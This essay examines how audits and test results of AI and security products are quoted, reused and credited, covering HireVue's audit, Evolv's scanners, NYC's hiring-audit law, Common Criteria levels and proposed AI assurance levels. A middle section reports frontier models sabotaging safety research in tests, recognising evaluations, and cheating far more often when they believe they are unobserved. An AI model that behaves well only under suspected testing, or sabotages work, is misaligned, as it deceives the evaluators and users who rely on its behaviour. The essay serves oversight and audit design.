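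The result reverses if the review is deep enough to find the fault and the reviewer refuses approval until the company repairs it. Leaving the product alone has an expected cost of $2 million. Making the repair and gaining the protection has an expected cost of $800,000, including the repair but not the review. The company would therefore prefer this to leaving the product alone as long as the review cost less than $1.2 million. Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as the starting price for a deeper review, which would bring the total to $1.8 million and save the company only $200,000. Making the repair without the review would save more, with an expected cost of $1.6 million. So a voluntary scheme may have trouble attracting companies to deep reviews unless the damages at stake are large, the reviews become cheaper, or buyers also pay more for a product that has passed one.

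## Audit and test results quoted by developers and sellers

Buyers will pay more for a product that has passed a deep review only if they hear about the review, and they usually hear about it from the seller, who chooses what to quote. The seller nearly always keeps the tester's name, which makes the quotation persuasive, but tends to leave out the version tested, the sample and the caveats. A finding about one use of one product can then read like a judgment of the whole company.

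### HireVue and the "representative" use case

HireVue controlled the scope of its audit by the consultancy ORCAA. The audit is unusually easy to check because both the auditor's summary and the company's press release are public. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), it covered only one use of HireVue's software, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded interview answers and simple games on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer interviewed the top candidates, rejected the bottom ones and had a person look at the rest.

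ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It ranked their concerns, read HireVue's documents on how the company builds and tests its models, and agreed on a list of improvements. ORCAA does not describe running the software on its own data. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

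In January 2021 HireVue (2021) published the result under a headline about leading the industry in ethical AI.

| Subject | ORCAA | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| What works as advertised | "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones | "[HireVue] assessments" |
| The use case | "not necessarily common or representative" of the business | "a representative use case" |
| Products left out | Custom assessments built for individual clients | Not mentioned |
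| Improvements after the audit | Accepted on HireVue's word | Not mentioned |

The release said that the audited assessment was for early-career candidates and told readers where to get the report. ORCAA had also asked for a difficult case, so some of HireVue's other products may have been easier to make fair. But a custom assessment might predict a client's own sales figures, which raises different questions, and the audit had not examined any of those. The word "representative" suggested that it had. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for personnel managers, repeated the word, although it also noted that the audit was not comprehensive.

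The phrase "work as advertised" also has a narrow meaning here. ORCAA considered whether the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. That doesn't establish whether high scorers become good employees, which clients presumably want to know. ORCAA said data security was outside its expertise and accepted HireVue's assurances, noting the company's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 approvals. A reader who took the audit as a general endorsement would therefore have been relying partly on two approvals that ORCAA had not examined.

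### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums, and says they use AI to tell weapons from harmless items. An American university centre for sports security tested the scanner and gave it good marks in a public report. BBC News reported in 2022 that a private version of the report contained a much worse result: the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but a school would want to know about even a 22% miss rate.

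In early 2024 Evolv announced that a British government security authority had tested the scanner. The authority told the BBC it does not do that kind of testing. A private laboratory had tested the scanner against the authority's specifications, but told the BBC that it was wrong to say the laboratory had "validated" the system. Evolv then changed its wording.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv that November. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, says the first count concerns false and unsubstantiated claims about the scanner's effectiveness. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that, at a school, the scanner missed a weapon that somebody later used in a stabbing. Staff then raised the sensitivity, and half of the alarms or half of the scans, depending on how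 one reads the figure, became false positives. A detection rate means little unless the seller also gives the sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate at that setting.

Evolv settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC, the order forbids Evolv from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing", among other things, and some schools got the right to cancel their contracts. GovTech reported that Evolv's interim chief executive said the company had appreciated the chance to show the FTC its scanner and its customers' "diligence in researching, testing and ultimately deploying" it.

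### When a quotation becomes deceptive

US law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Implied claims count too, and a true statement can mislead if the seller leaves out something important. The seller must also have a reasonable basis for the claim. In *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), the FTC tells companies that call a tool accurate and unbiased that they need proof when they make the claim, and that testing afterwards isn't enough. A seller that refers to tests must have at least as much evidence as the reference implies.

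By this standard, a company could deceive customers by accurately quoting a real audit if customers would reasonably think the audit covered products the auditor never saw. The bid for the X-ray program in the first example could count as deceptive, because "independently certified" implies that someone certified the version on offer.

From 2018 to 2024, the facial recognition company IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. It had submitted its algorithm to NIST for testing, and the FTC used NIST's public results to argue that the algorithm was not among the best performers. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that the company claimed to have trained its software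 on millions of faces, but the FTC said it used the faces of about 100,000 people.

The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy and lets it claim a lack of bias only if it can show "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). A capable outside tester had published results that any customer could have compared with the advertising. The claims still ran for about six years, so publishing test results helps only if somebody makes the comparison.

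An FTC case from April 2025 is closer to the problem of narrow results. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was suited only to academic writing and that it was right 53% of the time in an independent test on general text, little better than chance. In another case that year, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims about software meant to make websites accessible to disabled people. The FTC said the company had also presented paid reviews as independent opinions.

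These orders bind the companies they name, but they come years after the first sales, and they don't specify how much of an audit other sellers must disclose. An order that requires "reliable" testing also allows a competent but shallow test, as long as the company doesn't exaggerate it.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

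The main result is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.93. American guidelines on fair hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a very low ratio can therefore still comply with it, although the employer may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

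The city's rules also allow a form of reuse. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women, and at every employer half of the men pass. Half of the women pass at nine of the employers, but only 30% pass at the tenth. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.96 in the pooled data, and the tenth employer can post that figure even though its own ratio is 0.6.

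HireVue was quick to use the law in its publicity. In January 2023 it announced that DCI Consulting had begun auditing its algorithms under the proposed rules and that HireVue would post the results once the audit was complete, according to HrTech Cube's *HireVue Leads Industry in Fair And Ethical Hiring Practice*. That headline claimed leadership in fairness before the audit had results to report.

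Most employers seem to have published nothing. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the 18 published audits may well be better than average.

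*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with people working under the law, found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. It also found that some auditors had trouble getting data. Enforcement has been light. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

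### What METR tested and what Anthropic reported

Developers of the most capable AI models quote outside testers in their system cards. The research organisation METR tests, among other things, whether a model could automate AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. In 2026 METR examined several of Anthropic's Mythos models and published its own accounts, which readers can compare with Anthropic's.

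In its June summary of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) calls the work preliminary, and it uses the same word in its September summary of Mythos 5.1. In October, METR staff reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on the risk that the company's models pursue harmful aims of their own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, METR summarised its work on Mythos 5.2.

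| Subject | What METR had to work with | Limits METR stated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Remote access, 38 difficult software tasks, a little information from Anthropic | The tasks could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities |
| Mythos 5.1 | Remote access for 10 working days, three tests, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview | Preliminary, and not meant to check any threshold in Anthropic's policies |
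| Risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | "Relatively lightweight"; Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Mythos 5.2 | Remote access and some information from Anthropic | Observations dated from September, before METR finished a study with much more internal information |

Anthropic reported the limits of the Mythos 5.1 test faithfully. Its *System Card* (2026) reproduces METR's findings over about two pages, including METR's short access, its heavy reliance on Anthropic's own information, and the footnote about thresholds. It also prints METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model helped them. Those pages give readers nearly everything they need to judge the test, but they omit a note on METR's own page explaining that METR worked without pay and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed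 off on it.

The executive summary, which far more people will read, reduces those pages to one sentence, saying that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The assessment is that the risk from automated AI research is low and that the model's contribution to research is in line with current trends. The summary's sentence is defensible, since METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also saw one result that fitted an above-trend increase in some relevant skills, and it had said it was not checking Anthropic's threshold. Much of METR's evidence also came from Anthropic, so its findings were not fully independent confirmation.

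The card for Mythos 5.2 raised a different problem, because it quoted a METR review that a newer, deeper one had superseded. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain, and referred readers to the newer study of research inside Anthropic. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that study estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most system cards, argued that Anthropic should have treated its threshold for automated research as crossed.

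In the previous card, Anthropic argued that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR's central estimate is 1.9, just below a doubling, and its upper estimate is well above one, so the deeper study is much less reassuring than the words "consistent with" were in September. This doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, though, and the two organisations may be measuring slightly different things.

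The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) results could just as easily be quoted without their limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and reports "no confirmed instances". Somebody could quote that as proof that the models don't commit sabotage. In a later account of newer models, UK AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have known about the test. It also found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

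### Models that suspect a test

Testers of AI models increasingly have to worry that a model can detect when it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), report that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

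A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audit, which looked inside the model for signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The audit found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or heavily.

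Other experiments suggest that thoughts about being tested can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert rule-breaking by the models o3 and o4-mini. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to a summary in *AI safety at the frontier*. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

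peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler on Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task that offered an easy way to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work and the author calls it very tentative.

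If those rates held elsewhere, a reviewer who ran ten independent trials would have a 98% chance of catching at least one case of cheating by an unsuspecting model, but only a 52% chance if the model knew about the test. The developer could then truthfully report no cheating in ten trials, while a customer whose work doesn't look like a test would face the 34% cheating rate.

The danger depends on the model being able to tell tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, and behaved equally well there, the results would transfer. The 96% is therefore alarming mainly if the rate in real use is much lower, and outsiders rarely see that rate. Suspicion also matters more in tests of behaviour than in tests of ability, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. If it solves a hard problem, it has shown that it can, whatever it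 believed at the time.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that testers need access to a model's internal workings to detect test awareness that doesn't appear in its written output. Even with good access, it can be hard to tell why a model behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes. A seller who quotes a clean behavioural test result without mentioning these problems omits what may be its most important caveat.

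### Would strict rules discourage testing?

Much outside testing is voluntary, and a company that gets into trouble for quoting a test may decide not to have one. ORCAA credited HireVue for commissioning an audit when most companies never do. Fortune called it an example for other businesses, and ORCAA reproduced the passage on its website. If HireVue had been fined for using the word "representative", its competitors might have decided it was safer to say nothing.

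IntelliVision's case perhaps illustrates the objection better. The company submitted its algorithm to NIST for testing, and the FTC used the results against it. A competitor with a mediocre product could reasonably decide not to submit it, which would leave customers with less information.

Developers of frontier models can withhold access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported in September that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. The break was short, since the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but it shows how little a tester can insist on when developers take part voluntarily. The exclusion does not seem to have been about quotation rules.

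The strength of the objection depends on what the rule demands. Companies would have a strong reason to avoid testing if they had to publish every bad result. But a duty to print the tester's stated limits next to any quotation applies only when a company chooses to advertise the test, and a company that dislikes this can still be tested without publicizing it. Anthropic printed the limits METR stated at length in September and still worked with METR on the next model, so at least one large developer finds this tolerable. The tester could also approve the wording of any summary that uses its name, as METR did for its own section of the card. A small company may find even this burdensome if the tester is slow to reply, but it could always quote the tester's conclusion and caveats in full.

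Some companies would lose interest in testing if they could no longer exaggerate the results. The public would lose something too, since even an audit whose results are exaggerated can lead to repairs. Minority candidates gave short answers more often, and HireVue's audit prompted it to discover that its software was sending those answers to human reviewers at different rates for different ethnic groups. HireVue then changed how it handled short answers. But exaggerating results also reduces the reward for commissioning a serious review, as does hiding a review's depth.

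## Limiting recognition by the depth of the review

An authority can reward deep reviews by giving each approval credit only up to the depth of the review behind it. A three-week test over the internet would then count as no more than that, however many other authorities have accepted it. Britain's draft rules for American device clearances partly follow this approach, since they accept the weaker clearances only with further checks.

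To do this consistently, the authority needs a scale of assurance levels, which grade how deep a review was regardless of whether the system passed. It also needs a cap on the level it will credit to reviews from elsewhere. The cap can be lower than the level a reviewer claims, because the authority may be unable to tell whether a foreign reviewer did the deeper work well.

### The Common Criteria levels

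The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), an agreement among more than 30 countries on security certificates for computer products, has capped recognition by depth of review since 2000. A company that wants a certificate for a firewall, for example, first writes a "security target", which lists the parts of the product it wants evaluated and what they are supposed to do. It then hires an accredited laboratory to check those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how these evaluations go wrong, reports that they take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

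The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, and each adds to the one below. The names in this table come from a contents list published by DIN, Germany's standards institute.

| Level | Official name | Roughly what the evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Whether the security functions work as described |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Also the basic design and the developer's own tests |
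| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also more thorough tests and the controls on development |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also the detailed design and the source code |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Semi-formally, then formally, verified design | Also increasingly mathematical descriptions of the design |

Until 2014, members recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. A new version of the arrangement, dated 8 September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Members still recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile", a jointly agreed set of security requirements and tests for one type of product. Without such a profile, an EAL4 certificate counts as EAL2 abroad, according to CCRA's *Certified Products*, the official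 list. Other members then don't have to credit the laboratory's examination of the source code.

### Why the members lowered the cap

Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement. Two laboratories testing whether a firewall blocks forbidden traffic should get the same answer, but two searching its source code for weaknesses may look in different places. The joint profiles were meant to reduce this variation. In a note on its plans, CCRA (2012) said all members expected the profiles to help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective" results. Two countries disagreed with the EAL2 limit for products without a joint profile.

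Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German evaluation laboratory, attributed the change to distrust. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a post on the blog of his company, atsec, he wrote that some nations had apparently concluded they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. This was his inference, and the CCRA's note doesn't mention distrust. A reader replied that the real reasons were cost and delay, as some products were no longer on sale by the time their evaluations finished. Both explanations may be right, since a short list of agreed tests is quicker to run and easier for a foreign authority to trust.

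European countries recognize deeper reviews only within a smaller group. Under their SOG-IS agreement of 2010, members accept certificates up to EAL4 for products in general and up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists hardware with a security box as a second category that receives deep recognition.

Members accept these certificates from only some signatories. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, eight countries had signed when the agreement took effect, but only five of their certifiers qualified for ordinary products and four for smart cards. Spain's certifier qualified for ordinary products from the start, but for smart cards only from May 2013. A certifier can therefore be trusted for one level and type of product but not for all.

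### Complaints and effects

Krummeck's main complaint was that the new approach would turn evaluations into checklists, which he compared to letting a doctor diagnose only the diseases on a list. A year later, his colleague Helmut Kurth reported in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that none of the 119 protection profiles listed on the official website had been developed jointly in the new way. Kurth had also helped to write a profile for operating systems. It was fairly easy to agree on what the products should do, but close to impossible to agree on how to evaluate them. When somebody asked whether evaluators could read the source code of an open-source product, one national body at first said no, because this would make evaluations less comparable.

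Kurth did not object to joint profiles themselves. He thought the underlying problem was that the members had not specified how competent laboratories and national bodies must be or how to supervise them. A cap limits the damage from a weak laboratory abroad but doesn't improve the laboratory. Both men worked for a company that sold evaluations, so they had a commercial interest in deep ones, but Kurth's criticism is still convincing.

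NIAP, the authority that runs the US scheme, is more positive, and says in a brochure that the shift to profiles has improved the programme (NIAP, 2023). Patel explains that the US has gone further than the arrangement requires and stopped using the levels altogether. Every product of a given type must now meet the same profile exactly, and nobody can advertise a higher level.

Elsewhere, companies still pay for levels that most members don't recognize. In February 2026, CCRA's list included 36 firewalls and similar products, 26 of them certified at EAL4 or higher. The list shows no joint profile for any of them. Their makers may want recognition in Europe, where EAL4 still counts, or their customers may like the higher number. The market as a whole has not shrunk. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counted 275 certified products for 2019 and 367 for 2020.

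There seems to be no study of whether the lower cap made anyone safer. The closest evidence is about the levels themselves. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match thousands of certificates with a public database of security flaws, and found that certain evaluation requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws. This suggests that deeper evaluation has some value, although companies that accept strict requirements may also write better software to begin with. They also point out that researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, including some that let an attacker recover secret keys.

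### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its first two AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are the lighter and deeper reviews described at the start. Two further levels are meant to deal with companies that might deceive their auditors.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can find | What it cannot rule out |
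|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Remote queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal papers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
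| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Everything inside the models; all relevant staff, decisions and safety messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

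The levels also change what an auditor can reasonably say. In Brundage and colleagues' examples, an AAL-1 auditor reports that it found no evidence in three weeks of remote access that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor can say that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size exists, because it has tracked the company's use of computing power. Independence requirements also rise with the level, and from AAL-3 upwards someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

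Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year released a system within three months of the best. They don't recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone yet, because neither is feasible. But they say a very suspicious party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and they suggest that verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4. Rival governments could therefore accept very few of each other's approvals today.

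An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A seller who advertises "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion therefore tells the buyer only how thorough the audit was.

### The lowest of three independence scores

An audit can take months and still depend on the company it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander score three kinds of independence from 0 to 3. The first, discussed in connection with the EU's AI Act, is who controls and pays the auditor. The second is whether the auditor's AI tools share a model, software or safety filters with the system under audit, and the third is whether someone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores.

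Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, so the audit scores 3 for control. The audit scores 0 for shared technology because the auditor checks an AI agent with the same model that runs the agent. It scores another 0 because the auditor relies on the agent's own account of what it did. The audit's grade is 0. An average would give it 1, even though the auditor's model probably has the same blind spots as the agent, and the agent could have left its mistakes out of the account. If a company won't say which model its system uses, the score for shared technology can't exceed 1.

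The grade is useful as a warning but works poorly as a pass mark. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, an internal team with different technology and excellent records scores 1, 3 and 3, and reports at least 51.6% of the faults in every category the model covers. An outside firm with three scores of 2 gets a better grade but reports only 45.8% of the faults in its worst categories. These figures depend on assumed probabilities, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say the grade is not reliable enough to base a threshold on it alone. They want auditors to publish all three scores.

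### A worked acceptance rule

A hypothetical health authority could combine these ideas when hospitals want to use AI agents that reviewers abroad have approved. It would adapt the AALs to individual products and require level 1 for turning dictation into letters, level 2 for sorting patient referrals by urgency, and level 3 for changing drug doses without asking a doctor.

The authority then gives each approval a credited level, which is the lowest of three numbers:

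credited level = min(level of the review, independence grade, cap)

The cap is normally 1. It rises to 2 if the reviewer followed a test plan that the authority helped to write, much as a joint profile raises the limit for security products. If the credited level is below the required one, the authority runs extra tests aimed at what the missing level would have covered, and charges the developer for them. Whatever the credited level, it also tests anything different about its own hospitals.

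Two developers apply to sell agents that sort referrals. The first has an approval from a firm that it paid to test its agent remotely for three weeks. The firm used an older version of the agent's model as a checker and relied on the developer's logs. The second developer also paid its reviewer, but the review lasted five months and followed the joint test plan. The reviewer used a different company's model and kept records that nobody could alter without leaving traces.

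| | Shallow approval | Deep approval |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the review | 1 | 2 |
| Scores for control, technology and evidence | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Independence grade | 1 | 2 |
| Cap | 1 | 2 |
| Credited level | 1 | 2 |
| Required level | 2 | 2 |
| Extra tests | Most of a level 2 review, plus local referrals | Local referrals only |

For the first agent, the authority has to rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, inspect training logs, interview staff and check that the version on sale is the one the firm tested. This would cost nearly as much as a level 2 review. For the second agent, the authority needs only a few weeks to test it on referrals written in the local language and format. The developer that paid for the deep review therefore recovers much of its cost through lower fees and a faster decision.

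The earlier figures give a rough idea of the risk. A system that passed a shallow review had an 8.6% chance of being unsafe, compared with 1.2% after a deep review. Suppose that 3% of the systems that were safe abroad have a serious fault with local referrals, which neither reviewer could have found. The risks then rise to about 11.3% and 4.1%. If the extra tests catch 80% of the faults they look for and wrongly fail 5% of the other systems, the risks fall to about 2.6% and 1.8%. The authority can therefore accept both agents with similar confidence, but it has to do far more work on the one that had the shallow review.

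The rule can be harsh. If the second reviewer had relied on the developer's ordinary logs, its evidence score would be 1 and five months of work would count as level 1. The authority should then read the full report before deciding what to repeat, since collecting a few important records again might be enough. The formula also compares scores from three different scales, which are only roughly comparable. It is therefore better used to decide what to examine more closely than to automatically set how much of a review to recognize.

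### Objections to levels and caps

Levels can turn into marketing labels. MK Smart, a Vietnamese smart-card company, had two configurations of one passport chip evaluated. Applus+ Laboratories' *MK Smart strengthens its eID portfolio with Common Criteria certification* reports that the configuration with basic access control reached EAL4+ and the one with more advanced protection reached EAL5+. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* opens by reporting EAL5+ for the chip's operating system. A government planning to use the basic configuration could easily assume that it had reached EAL5+.

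The plus sign is even less informative, because it can stand for almost any addition. On CCRA's list, one EAL4+ firewall has a plus for its maker's procedure for fixing flaws, while an EAL4+ gateway has one partly because evaluators tested its resistance to highly skilled attackers. AI labels could cause similar confusion. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in their work that somebody had already used "AI Assurance Level" to mean something very different, and that "AAL" is also an established grade for login security. An authority should therefore compute the level itself from the facts about the review, as the invented authority does, and ignore the label in the advertisement.

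A deep review can also examine the wrong things. Windows had an EAL4 certificate in 2004, but Janovsky and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis, report that the evaluation assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. That assumption did not hold on the internet. Patel describes a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Companies can also leave a product's most popular features outside the security target, or declare that another system will handle passwords, so that nobody evaluates how well that system handles them. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that a high independence grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance".

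This is the most serious objection, because a higher level doesn't fix the problem and may hide it. The authority has to check what the review covered before it looks at the level. If a five-month review of the referral agent covered only how well it protects patients' data, the authority should give the agent no credit for sorting referrals safely. Joint test plans help because the authority can insist on its own questions in advance. But a plan can go out of date, and Krummeck was right that a fixed list misses whatever its writers did not think of. Good plans would therefore leave reviewers some time to follow their own suspicions.

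Caps can also protect domestic firms. A foreign company with a deep approval may have to pay for much of the same work again, while a local competitor deals with a single reviewer. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* argues that access to global markets increases investment in innovation and that assessments should follow internationally harmonised standards. Cisco sells network equipment worldwide, so it has an interest in this. But buyers can lose too: atsec (2012) warned that customers who wanted an evaluation outside the arrangement would have to pay its full cost.

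An authority can make protectionism harder by requiring the same level of review for domestic and foreign products and publishing the reasons for each extra test. A rule that requires level 2 for foreign agents that sort referrals, but only level 1 for domestic ones, has little to do with safety. The authority should also tell foreign reviewers how to qualify for a higher cap, as Spain's certifier did for smart cards.

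Finally, few organisations can yet perform the higher levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best current practice. They expected AAL-2 to be possible in the first half of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if investment started soon. They estimated each of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The health authority therefore could not find a reviewer for the agent that changes drug doses, and it could not make up for this with its own tests.

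The authority could still allow a safer use of the agent, in which a doctor has to approve every change of dose. An undetected fault would then be less likely to reach a patient, so a level 2 review may be enough. Hospitals would lose some of the time they hoped to save, and tired doctors may approve changes without reading them, so the authority would need to check how often doctors reject a change. If the authority instead relabeled the best available review as level 3, hospitals could use the agent without a doctor's approval, based on evidence the authority had already judged too weak.

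## The evidence that should accompany a reused approval

The invented health authority could work out how much credit to give each approval because it knew how long the review took, who paid for it and whose records the reviewer relied on. A relying party can't learn any of this from the word "passed" on a certificate, so it needs at least the following facts.

| Fact | What it helps the relying party judge |
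|---|---|
| Exact version, including connected tools and filters | Whether the reviewer examined the product now on sale |
| Scope and intended use | Whether the review covered the planned use |
| Standard and pass mark | Which faults could have made the system fail |
| Access | Which faults the reviewer could have seen |
| Time spent | How far the reviewer could go beyond routine tests |
| Who chose and paid the reviewer | How much the reviewer stood to lose by failing the system |
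| Failed tests and earlier failed reviews | Whether the pass came after several attempts |
| Exclusions, with reasons | What still needs testing |
| Expiry date | When to stop relying on the approval even if nothing seems to have changed |
| Voiding events | Which changes end the approval early |

Developers have most to gain from leaving out failed reviews. In the earlier example of companies that try several reviewers, a system that passed its only review had a 3.4% chance of being unsafe. For a system that failed one independent review and then passed another, with no changes in between, the chance would be about 33%. A repair would make the earlier failure much less worrying, so the record should describe any repairs as well as failed reviews.

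Exclusions are easy to miss even in honest records. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a company that records the contents of web pages so that others can verify them later. It had to set aside 82 of its 3,413 addresses because it might have captured only part of the page. In most of these cases, its software had stopped reading at a size limit. Such a record can be tamper-proof and still cover only the top of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the reviewer excluded and why.

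### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for most of these facts. A card has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who checked the report. In each part, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of an existing document.

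The accompanying checklist covers the version, the excluded components, confidentiality agreements and "obsolescence criteria", which are changes that would make the evaluation out of date, such as substantial further training or a new setting for the system. It has no direct question about earlier reviews that the system failed, which is a significant gap.

Staufer and colleagues compared this format with 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers.

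| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Some limitations | 18 of 20 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Auditors' access, time or computing power | 7 |
| Whether anyone checked the report before publication | 4 |
| Auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Changes that would make the evaluation out of date | 0 |

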